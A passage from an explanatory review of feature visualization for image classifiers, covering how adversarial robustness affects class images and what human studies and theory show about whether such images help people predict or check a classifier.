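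Classifier guidance originally used a classifier trained on noisy images but not on adversarial ones. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaced it with an adversarially trained classifier and got better images from the same random seeds and class labels. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) found that classifiers trained only on clean images become much less accurate on noisy ones and give unstable guidance, and proposed a way to stabilize their gradients.

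In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) use a robust classifier to correct a flow-matching model, which turns noise into an image by following a learned path. They run the path backward from real photographs and train the classifier to tell the resulting intermediate images from those the generator produces going forward. The classifier's gradient then nudges generated images toward paths that end in real photographs. Adversarial training keeps this gradient stable and meaningful. In all these methods, most of the realism comes from the generator, so the finished images are weak evidence of what the classifier has learned.

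### Features below the class scores

A class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below it, so recognizable class images should be built from recognizable features. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested this by maximizing single units in that layer, with no regularizer. In a robust ResNet-50, maximizing a unit produced the same concept whether the starting image was noise or a photograph, and the test photographs that activated the unit most also contained that concept. In a standard ResNet-50, the results often looked much like the starting image or contained abstract patterns. Random shifts and rotations improved the images from another standard network, VGG16, but those images were still much harder to recognize than the robust network's.

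Engstrom and colleagues also changed one photograph until its activations in this layer matched those of a second photograph. With the standard network, the result often still looked like the first photograph, even though its activations were almost the same as the second's. With the robust network, the result resembled the second photograph, even when the photographs showed objects outside the training classes. Two images that look completely different to a person can therefore have matching activations in a standard network, which helps explain how gradient ascent can reach a high class score without producing a recognizable image of the object.

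Engstrom and colleagues argued that their visualizations depend only on the model, because they used no regularizer. But adversarial training builds in the assumption that small pixel changes should not matter, which they call a prior on the features. This assumption shapes the network's weights rather than the gradient ascent, so the images are faithful to the robust network.

### Robustness without adversarial training

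Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing. This method averages a network's output f over many noisy copies of the image:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + noise)]

A smoothed classifier averages a classifier's output over copies of an image x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. A small change to x hardly affects this average, so the smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same within some distance of the image. Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs and averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step of the ascent. The resulting images resembled the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network, while a standard network gave images that looked like noise. Maximizing the average class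 score worked better than maximizing the log probability.

The amount of smoothing affected the composition of the images. With σ = 0.25, the ascent scattered features of the class over the image, much as in the 2013 class images. With σ = 1, it tended to produce one coherent object. An intermediate setting gave a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes. Whether a class image has repeated parts therefore depends partly on the classifier. Some of the improvement may come from averaging the gradient, which can reduce noise on its own. But here the averaging is part of the classifier's definition, so these are class images of the smoothed classifier, not of the network inside it.

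Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the question. They trained networks on unaltered photographs to have readable gradients and then checked whether this made them robust. Their training error was

L(x, c) + μ × Σ_k [1 − cos(∇S_k(x), g_k(x))]

The second term, weighted by μ, is small when the input gradient of each class score points in the same direction as a target g_k. A simple target points from the current image toward the average photograph of class k. A more principled target, computed with a diffusion model, is the gradient of the log-density of images of class k minus the same gradient for images in general. By Bayes' rule, this is the gradient that log P_k should have. The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

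| Training | No attack | Change of norm 0.5 | Up to 8 levels per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients toward class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial (L2 norm) | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

Ganz and colleagues also found that a larger μ made the gradients more readable and the network more robust. On a vision transformer, the diffusion targets gave better results than adversarial training, with and without an attack. The researchers tested only images up to 96 pixels wide and judged readability by eye. Still, the gain in robustness shows that the training changed the networks' predictions, rather than only adding the same function to every class score.

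### Gradients that follow natural images

Srinivas and colleagues proposed that robust classifiers have readable gradients because they are less sensitive to changes that move an image off the manifold of natural images. This manifold is a thin, curved surface within the space of all images. Some small changes to a photograph move it along the surface to other natural images, while others, such as adding grain, move it off the surface.

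Let u be a small random change and u_off the part of it that points off the surface. A function f, such as the output for one class, has off-manifold robustness ρ₁ if

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁

Now let P project any direction onto the surface at x. The gradient is aligned with the surface to degree ρ₂ if

||∇f(x) − P∇f(x)||² / ||∇f(x)||² ≤ ρ₂

Their theorem shows that the two conditions are equivalent, with ρ₁ = ρ₂, for Gaussian noise whose size shrinks toward zero. This is because a tiny change u alters f by about ∇f · u, so both fractions measure the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. Suppose images have two pixels and natural images lie along the horizontal axis. With a gradient of (1, 3), both fractions are 9/10 = 0.9. If robust training shrinks the gradient to (1, 0.5), they fall to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and the gradient points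 mostly toward other natural images.

Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, so the theorem doesn't explain why it would reduce sensitivity off the surface more than sensitivity along it. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell photographs apart, so reducing it raises the training error. Sensitivity off the surface can fall without raising that error.

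A second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, which computes the best possible answer from full knowledge of how images of each class are distributed. For equally common classes, its gradient is

∇log P_c = ∇log p(x | c) − Σ_k P_k ∇log p(x | k)

Every term on the right points along the surface, so the gradient does too. Suppose also that part of the image, such as the background, is unrelated to the class. It contributes equally to every term and cancels out, like a function added to every class score. The gradient therefore lies only in the parts of the image that help identify the class, which Srinivas and colleagues call the signal. If lawn mowers stand on grass more often than other objects do, grass is part of the signal. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that with many varied classes there may be no unrelated part.

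To test the account, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of robustness and estimated the surface with an autoencoder. They found three regimes:

- Weak robustness: the classifier is accurate but still sensitive to changes off the surface, and its gradients look noisy.
- Bayes-aligned robustness: sensitivity off the surface has fallen below sensitivity along it, the classifier is still accurate, and its gradients are the most readable.
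- Excessive robustness: sensitivity along the surface falls too, accuracy drops steeply, and the gradients become less readable again.

Readability was scored by how visually similar the gradients were to those of a diffusion model. The same pattern appeared with several training methods, including the gradient-norm penalty that had improved Srinivas and Fleuret's class images.

The three regimes strongly support a link between the two kinds of sensitivity and readable gradients. The explanation of how robust training produces the difference is less secure, and Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof of it. The theorem also describes tiny changes to natural images, while gradient ascent may start from a blank or random image and change it greatly. Readable gradients on photographs therefore don't guarantee that the ascent will produce a recognizable picture.

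### Starting from noise

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from images with random pixel values, followed the gradient of log P_c and stopped once P_c exceeded 90%. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all the results looked like noise, even for robust networks. One network that withstood attacks on 43% of test images produced nothing recognizable. Another that withstood attacks on 60% produced a recognizable dog and horse, and one that withstood attacks on 71% produced a horse, a dog and a deer. On ImageNet, some robust networks produced textures and parts of objects.

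Salvatore and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions these high-confidence images vary in. The estimate was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 for a standard network and about 250 for even the most robust networks, compared with about 10 for photographs of a class. The recognizable images came from classes with unusually low estimates, so robust networks still assign high confidence to a wide range of images that people would not recognize.

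The contrast with Santurkar and colleagues' pictures is partly due to the procedure. An ascent that stops at 90% can finish without removing the noise in its starting image. For standard networks, the ascent stopped after barely changing the image, so most of the noise in those results was there from the start. For the most robust networks, the image moved further than the typical distance between two random images, but noise usually remained. Salvatore and colleagues also used different networks, trained against a limit on each pixel's change instead of on the change's overall norm. Robustness makes recognizable images possible, but the results also depend on the starting image and the stopping rule.

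### Evidence about standard classifiers

Engstrom et al. and Kaur et al. ran the same gradient ascent from the same starting images on standard and robust networks, and only the robust ones gave recognizable results. Part of the noise in the standard networks' images must therefore come from the weights that standard training produces. Gradient ascent alone can't explain the noise, and strides and pooling don't make it unavoidable, because a robust ResNet-50 has the same layers as a standard one.

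It is less clear whether standard classifiers use those noisy patterns to recognize photographs. They do in Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem, where the standard classifier is so accurate because of the weak features. In Srinivas and colleagues' account, much of the noise is sensitivity to changes that natural images never contain, and removing it doesn't reduce accuracy. The drop in accuracy after adversarial training favors the first view, at least in part. Santurkar and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for a standard one. The surface in the CIFAR-10 experiments was also only an estimate, from an autoencoder that compressed 3,072 pixel values into 128 numbers. The compression could easily have lost fine details that help a classifier, and those details would then have been counted as lying off the surface.

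If standard classifiers do rely on such details, a robust network's images are a poor guide to what those classifiers use. In the toy problem, the robust classifier's image would show the strong feature, which a classifier that averages the weak ones doesn't use. The image would be clear and accurate for the robust classifier, but wrong for the standard one. Training a robust network on the same photographs and visualizing it can suggest which visible features are available for telling the classes apart, but it can't show which ones the original network uses.

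*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) explains a classifier's decision by altering an image, and uses separate, adversarially trained networks to favor alterations that look natural to people. These networks act as a learned image prior and have the same drawback as a generator, because the natural look of an alteration may come from them and not from the classifier being explained.

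## Do class images help people predict or check what a classifier does?

People can use a class image to recognize the class, to predict how the classifier will respond to new photographs, or to find a possible fault, such as reliance on the background. Suppose an image for "lawn mower" shows a mower on grass. A person could recognize the class by naming the mower, predict whether covering the wheels or the grass would lower the score more, or suspect that the classifier counts grass as evidence for mowers. Success at recognition doesn't imply success at the other two tasks, since most people can name a mower without knowing anything about the classifier.

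Researchers have tested recognition and prediction with human participants, but two of the main prediction experiments used units inside the network instead of class scores. The evidence on finding faults comes mostly from individual cases.

### Recognizing the class

Görgün and colleagues tested how well 58 people could interpret images made with VITAL, which matches the network's responses to real photographs. In one task, participants rated how well an image matched a class name on a scale from 1 to 5. VITAL's images received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as those of other methods. Because seeing the name tells people what to look for, the researchers also showed images without names and asked for a word or short description. They measured how close each description was to the class name using a text encoder, a program that turns phrases into lists of numbers. VITAL's median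 similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. At the 5% quantile, near the bottom of the range, its similarity was close to 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

VITAL's images are clearly easier to recognize. But an ordinary photograph of the class would probably do at least as well in these tasks while revealing nothing about the classifier. A good result for VITAL also partly measures how well it imitates such photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain a network. Zhou and colleagues distinguish images that people can't interpret from images that don't reflect how the model behaves, and a recognition test detects only the first problem.

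A third task in the VITAL study also tested resemblance to photographs, this time for images of internal units. Participants rated how closely a unit's image resembled the pieces of photographs that activated the unit most, and VITAL scored higher than MACO.

### Choosing the photograph a unit prefers

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could predict which photographs strongly activate feature maps in the middle of GoogLeNet. It did not test predictions of class scores. Participants saw reference images for a feature map, either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

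| Reference images shown | Participants | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with high and nine with low activation | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine with high and nine with low activation | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One with high activation | 23 | 65% | 73% |

Participants performed close to chance without any references, so the synthetic images did help. Photographs helped more, and with them, participants who answered correctly were more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Choosing feature maps that looked especially easy to interpret made no significant difference.

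These accuracies are probably close to the best one can expect, because Borowski and colleagues designed the task to be as easy as possible. The two photographs in each pair came from opposite extremes of the feature map's activation range. Choosing between photographs with similar activations would be harder.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this design by saying that people mainly want to understand how networks respond to natural images. That is reasonable if prediction is the only goal, but participants can do the task without knowing what causes the response. If a unit detects branches, someone who thinks it detects birds will still usually choose the right photograph, because birds and branches tend to appear together.

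### Predicting the effect of hiding part of a photograph

A year later, many of the same researchers tested whether synthetic images help people identify what causes a unit to activate, as *Feature Visualization* had suggested they should. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, again used internal units of GoogLeNet. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different part. They placed one patch to lower the activation as much as possible and the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants studied nine reference images and then chose the copy with the higher activation. A person who mistakes a branch detector for a bird detector should now fail, because hiding the bird and hiding the branch affect the activation differently.

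Among the experiment's 323 online participants, those who saw synthetic images were right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no reference images. Participants who saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or partly blurred photographs were right 66% to 67% of the time, which was not significantly different from the result for synthetic images. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants.

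Participants who saw the synthetic images scored only about five percentage points higher than two simple rules that ignore the network. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area.

Participants may have struggled partly because of the task itself. The blurred photographs left only the most important patch sharp, which nearly gives away the answer, yet they didn't help more than the others. All the hidden squares were the same size, so they could cover the important feature only roughly, and participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. The experiment is good evidence that synthetic images have no special advantage over photographs in revealing causes, but weaker evidence about how much either could help in an easier task.

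Fel and colleagues adapted this experiment to class scores, so their study is the most relevant of the prediction studies to class images. They used three classifiers (a VGG16, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer) and 19 classes, including "peacock", "cowboy boot" and "broccoli". One patch lowered the class score as much as possible, while the other covered a different object or another part of the same object. In a pilot with 42 people, the second patch had often covered the background, and participants were right 83% of the time without seeing any class images.

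The main analysis covered 174 participants in four groups. One group saw no images, one saw images made with the Fourier method, and two saw MACO images, one of them with a mask that faded out the less important areas. Fel and colleagues compared the groups' odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. Seeing MACO images rather than none multiplied the odds by about 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it. A person who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right about 75% of the time with the masked images and 79% with the unmasked ones. The Fourier images made no significant difference. Participants found the vision transformer harder to predict than the other two classifiers.

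MACO's benefit is substantial, but it might come only from participants recognizing the object in the class image. If a photograph shows a cowboy boot and a hat, and each copy hides one of them, a participant who recognizes a boot in the class image will choose the copy that shows the boot. The words "cowboy boot" might have helped just as much, but no group received the class name instead of an image. No group saw photographs of the class either, although photographs had matched or beaten synthetic images in the earlier experiments. The study therefore doesn't show that participants learned anything about the classifier beyond which class to look for. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL performed best in a multiple-choice test based on the same protocol.

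### What the highest and lowest points can guarantee

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examines what a viewer could conclude from a perfect visualization. It assumes that the viewer knows the image x_max with the highest output, f_max, and the image x_min with the lowest output, f_min. Pixel values and outputs lie between 0 and 1. The viewer then has to predict the output f(x) for other images.

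One can always guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method of interpreting the visualization can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any such method and any network, there is another network with exactly the same visualization for which the method's largest error is at least

(f_max − f_min)/2

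They also proved that no method can guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether an output is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both results hold even if we know the network was trained to minimize its errors on a dataset.

Even two linear functions of two pixels can illustrate the problem:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f and g both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualizations are identical. But for the image (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

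In this example, the result depends on how the ascent limits the image. With an L2 penalty of λ = 0.5 instead of limits on each pixel, the class images would be (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which reveal the weights exactly. But the penalty doesn't solve the problem for nonlinear networks, as the two toy networks for dumbbells and arms illustrate.

The proofs concern guarantees for every possible network, so visualizations may still be useful for the networks people actually train. Participants in the experiments predicted better than chance, presumably because they could assume that similar-looking photographs produce similar activations. In the theory, too, a viewer who knows that the output changes slowly enough as the pixels change can tell whether an output is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

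### How a network processes its own class images

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether a real classifier processes class images the same way as photographs. They made class images for GoogLeNet with the Fourier method and compared the activations these images produced in each layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. They measured similarity with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes.

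The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations from a class image for "cat" were about as different from a cat photograph's activations as a pizza photograph's would be. The class image therefore reaches a high score largely by activating different units than photographs of cats do.

Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a class image can have unnatural colors and still contain the right parts. Geirhos and colleagues were more concerned about the middle and upper layers, where units are supposed to respond to object parts and more complex concepts. The result is strong evidence that these particular images don't show how GoogLeNet recognizes photographs. It is also consistent with the MACO study, in which Fourier images did not help participants.

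The check covered one classifier and one visualization method, and newer methods may do better. VITAL would have an advantage because it is designed to match the activations for photographs. Geirhos and colleagues regard passing the check as necessary but not sufficient, so a method can pass it and still be misleading.

They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce misleading visualizations while barely changing its outputs for photographs.

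Geirhos and colleagues still think visualizations are useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it. They recommend always combining them with other methods, such as looking at real photographs that activate the visualized unit. A class image can therefore be useful even if it is an unreliable explanation, as long as it gives researchers a hypothesis they can test in other ways.

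### Finding faults

*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (Offert, 2017) discusses an early case, in which Gabriel Goh synthesized images to get extreme scores from Yahoo's filter for pornographic images. The images at the "safe" end showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh suggested that the developers had probably used such scenes as examples of harmless images. Yahoo had released the filter without its training data, so the images provided a clue to what that data contained. But some of the scenery may have come from the 2016 image generator that Goh used. Comparing the filter's scores for real landscapes with its scores for other harmless photographs, such as offices, would help test Goh's suggestion.

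Görgün and colleagues found a possible fault in a ResNet-50 by visualizing the three internal units most relevant to the class "pineapple". The images suggested that the units detect groups of fruit, and many training photographs for this class do show several fruits together. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network had learned a peculiarity of its training photographs. Testing the network on photographs of single pineapples would show whether this causes mistakes.

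A more thorough recent case involves concept directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's activations that separate images containing something, such as a car, from images without it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) computed directions for 148 concepts in a ResNet-50. On average, these directions classified 81% of test images correctly. The researchers then collected images that a direction had wrongly identified as containing its concept, and computed a new direction using these images instead of the real examples. The new directions still had an average accuracy of 74%, although their training included no images of the concept. Much of the original accuracy could therefore have come from things that often appear alongside the concept, rather than from the concept itself.

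Gradient ascent on the original "car" direction produced pieces of road and vegetation. These became much less prominent after Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the component that the "car" direction shared with the direction based on mistaken images. The synthesized images helped identify what the "car" direction represented besides cars, which the accuracy figures could not do. However, the photographs that best matched the direction also pointed to roads and vegetation.

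The images also didn't reveal a fault in the direction for "building", which often relied on the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps as a sign that the scene was outdoors. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this with a map of how much each part of a photograph contributed to the result, and noted that other visualization methods don't easily reveal it. The gradient ascent used random rotations, resizing and cropping, which may have averaged out a cue tied to a fixed position.

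*SALVE* uses a synthesized image to help interpret a feature that a sparse autoencoder found in a ResNet-18. Starting from noise, the image developed round shapes with the texture of a golf ball. Average activations had already linked the feature to the golf ball class, so the image mainly confirmed that link and showed what the feature looks like. Editing the classifier's weights gave stronger evidence that such features affect its answers. Weakening the weights connected to a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero, with little effect on the other classes. For a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball, the same edit changed the answer from "church" to "golf ball".

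The same study also found a less obvious dependence, on a feature that responds to towers. Suppressing this feature hardly affected accuracy for churches but lowered it for petrol pumps, apparently because the classifier recognizes some old, column-shaped pumps by their resemblance to towers. The clue to the feature's meaning came from the photographs that activated it most, not from a synthesized image.

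Synthesized images sometimes help very little. In *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026) studied a network that counts the bacterial colonies in a small image and often confuses clusters of three to six. They visualized individual filters, not class scores, and got simple textures and some red blobs that vaguely resembled colonies. They concluded that the images gave little insight into the problem.

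Other evidence was more informative. Most errors were between neighboring classes, such as four and five colonies, and the classes from three to six overlapped heavily in plots of the network's outputs. The network's developers had expected more evenly balanced training data to improve the results. Zheng and colleagues tried this by discarding images until all classes were the same size, but the F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, fell from 0.82 to 0.76. They concluded that the main problem was that the clusters looked alike. However, the balanced training set contained less than a quarter of the original images, so a larger balanced set might still help.

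Class images might not have revealed the problem either. They tend to contain repeated parts, so the number of colonies in an image for "four colonies" would be a poor guide to how the network counts.
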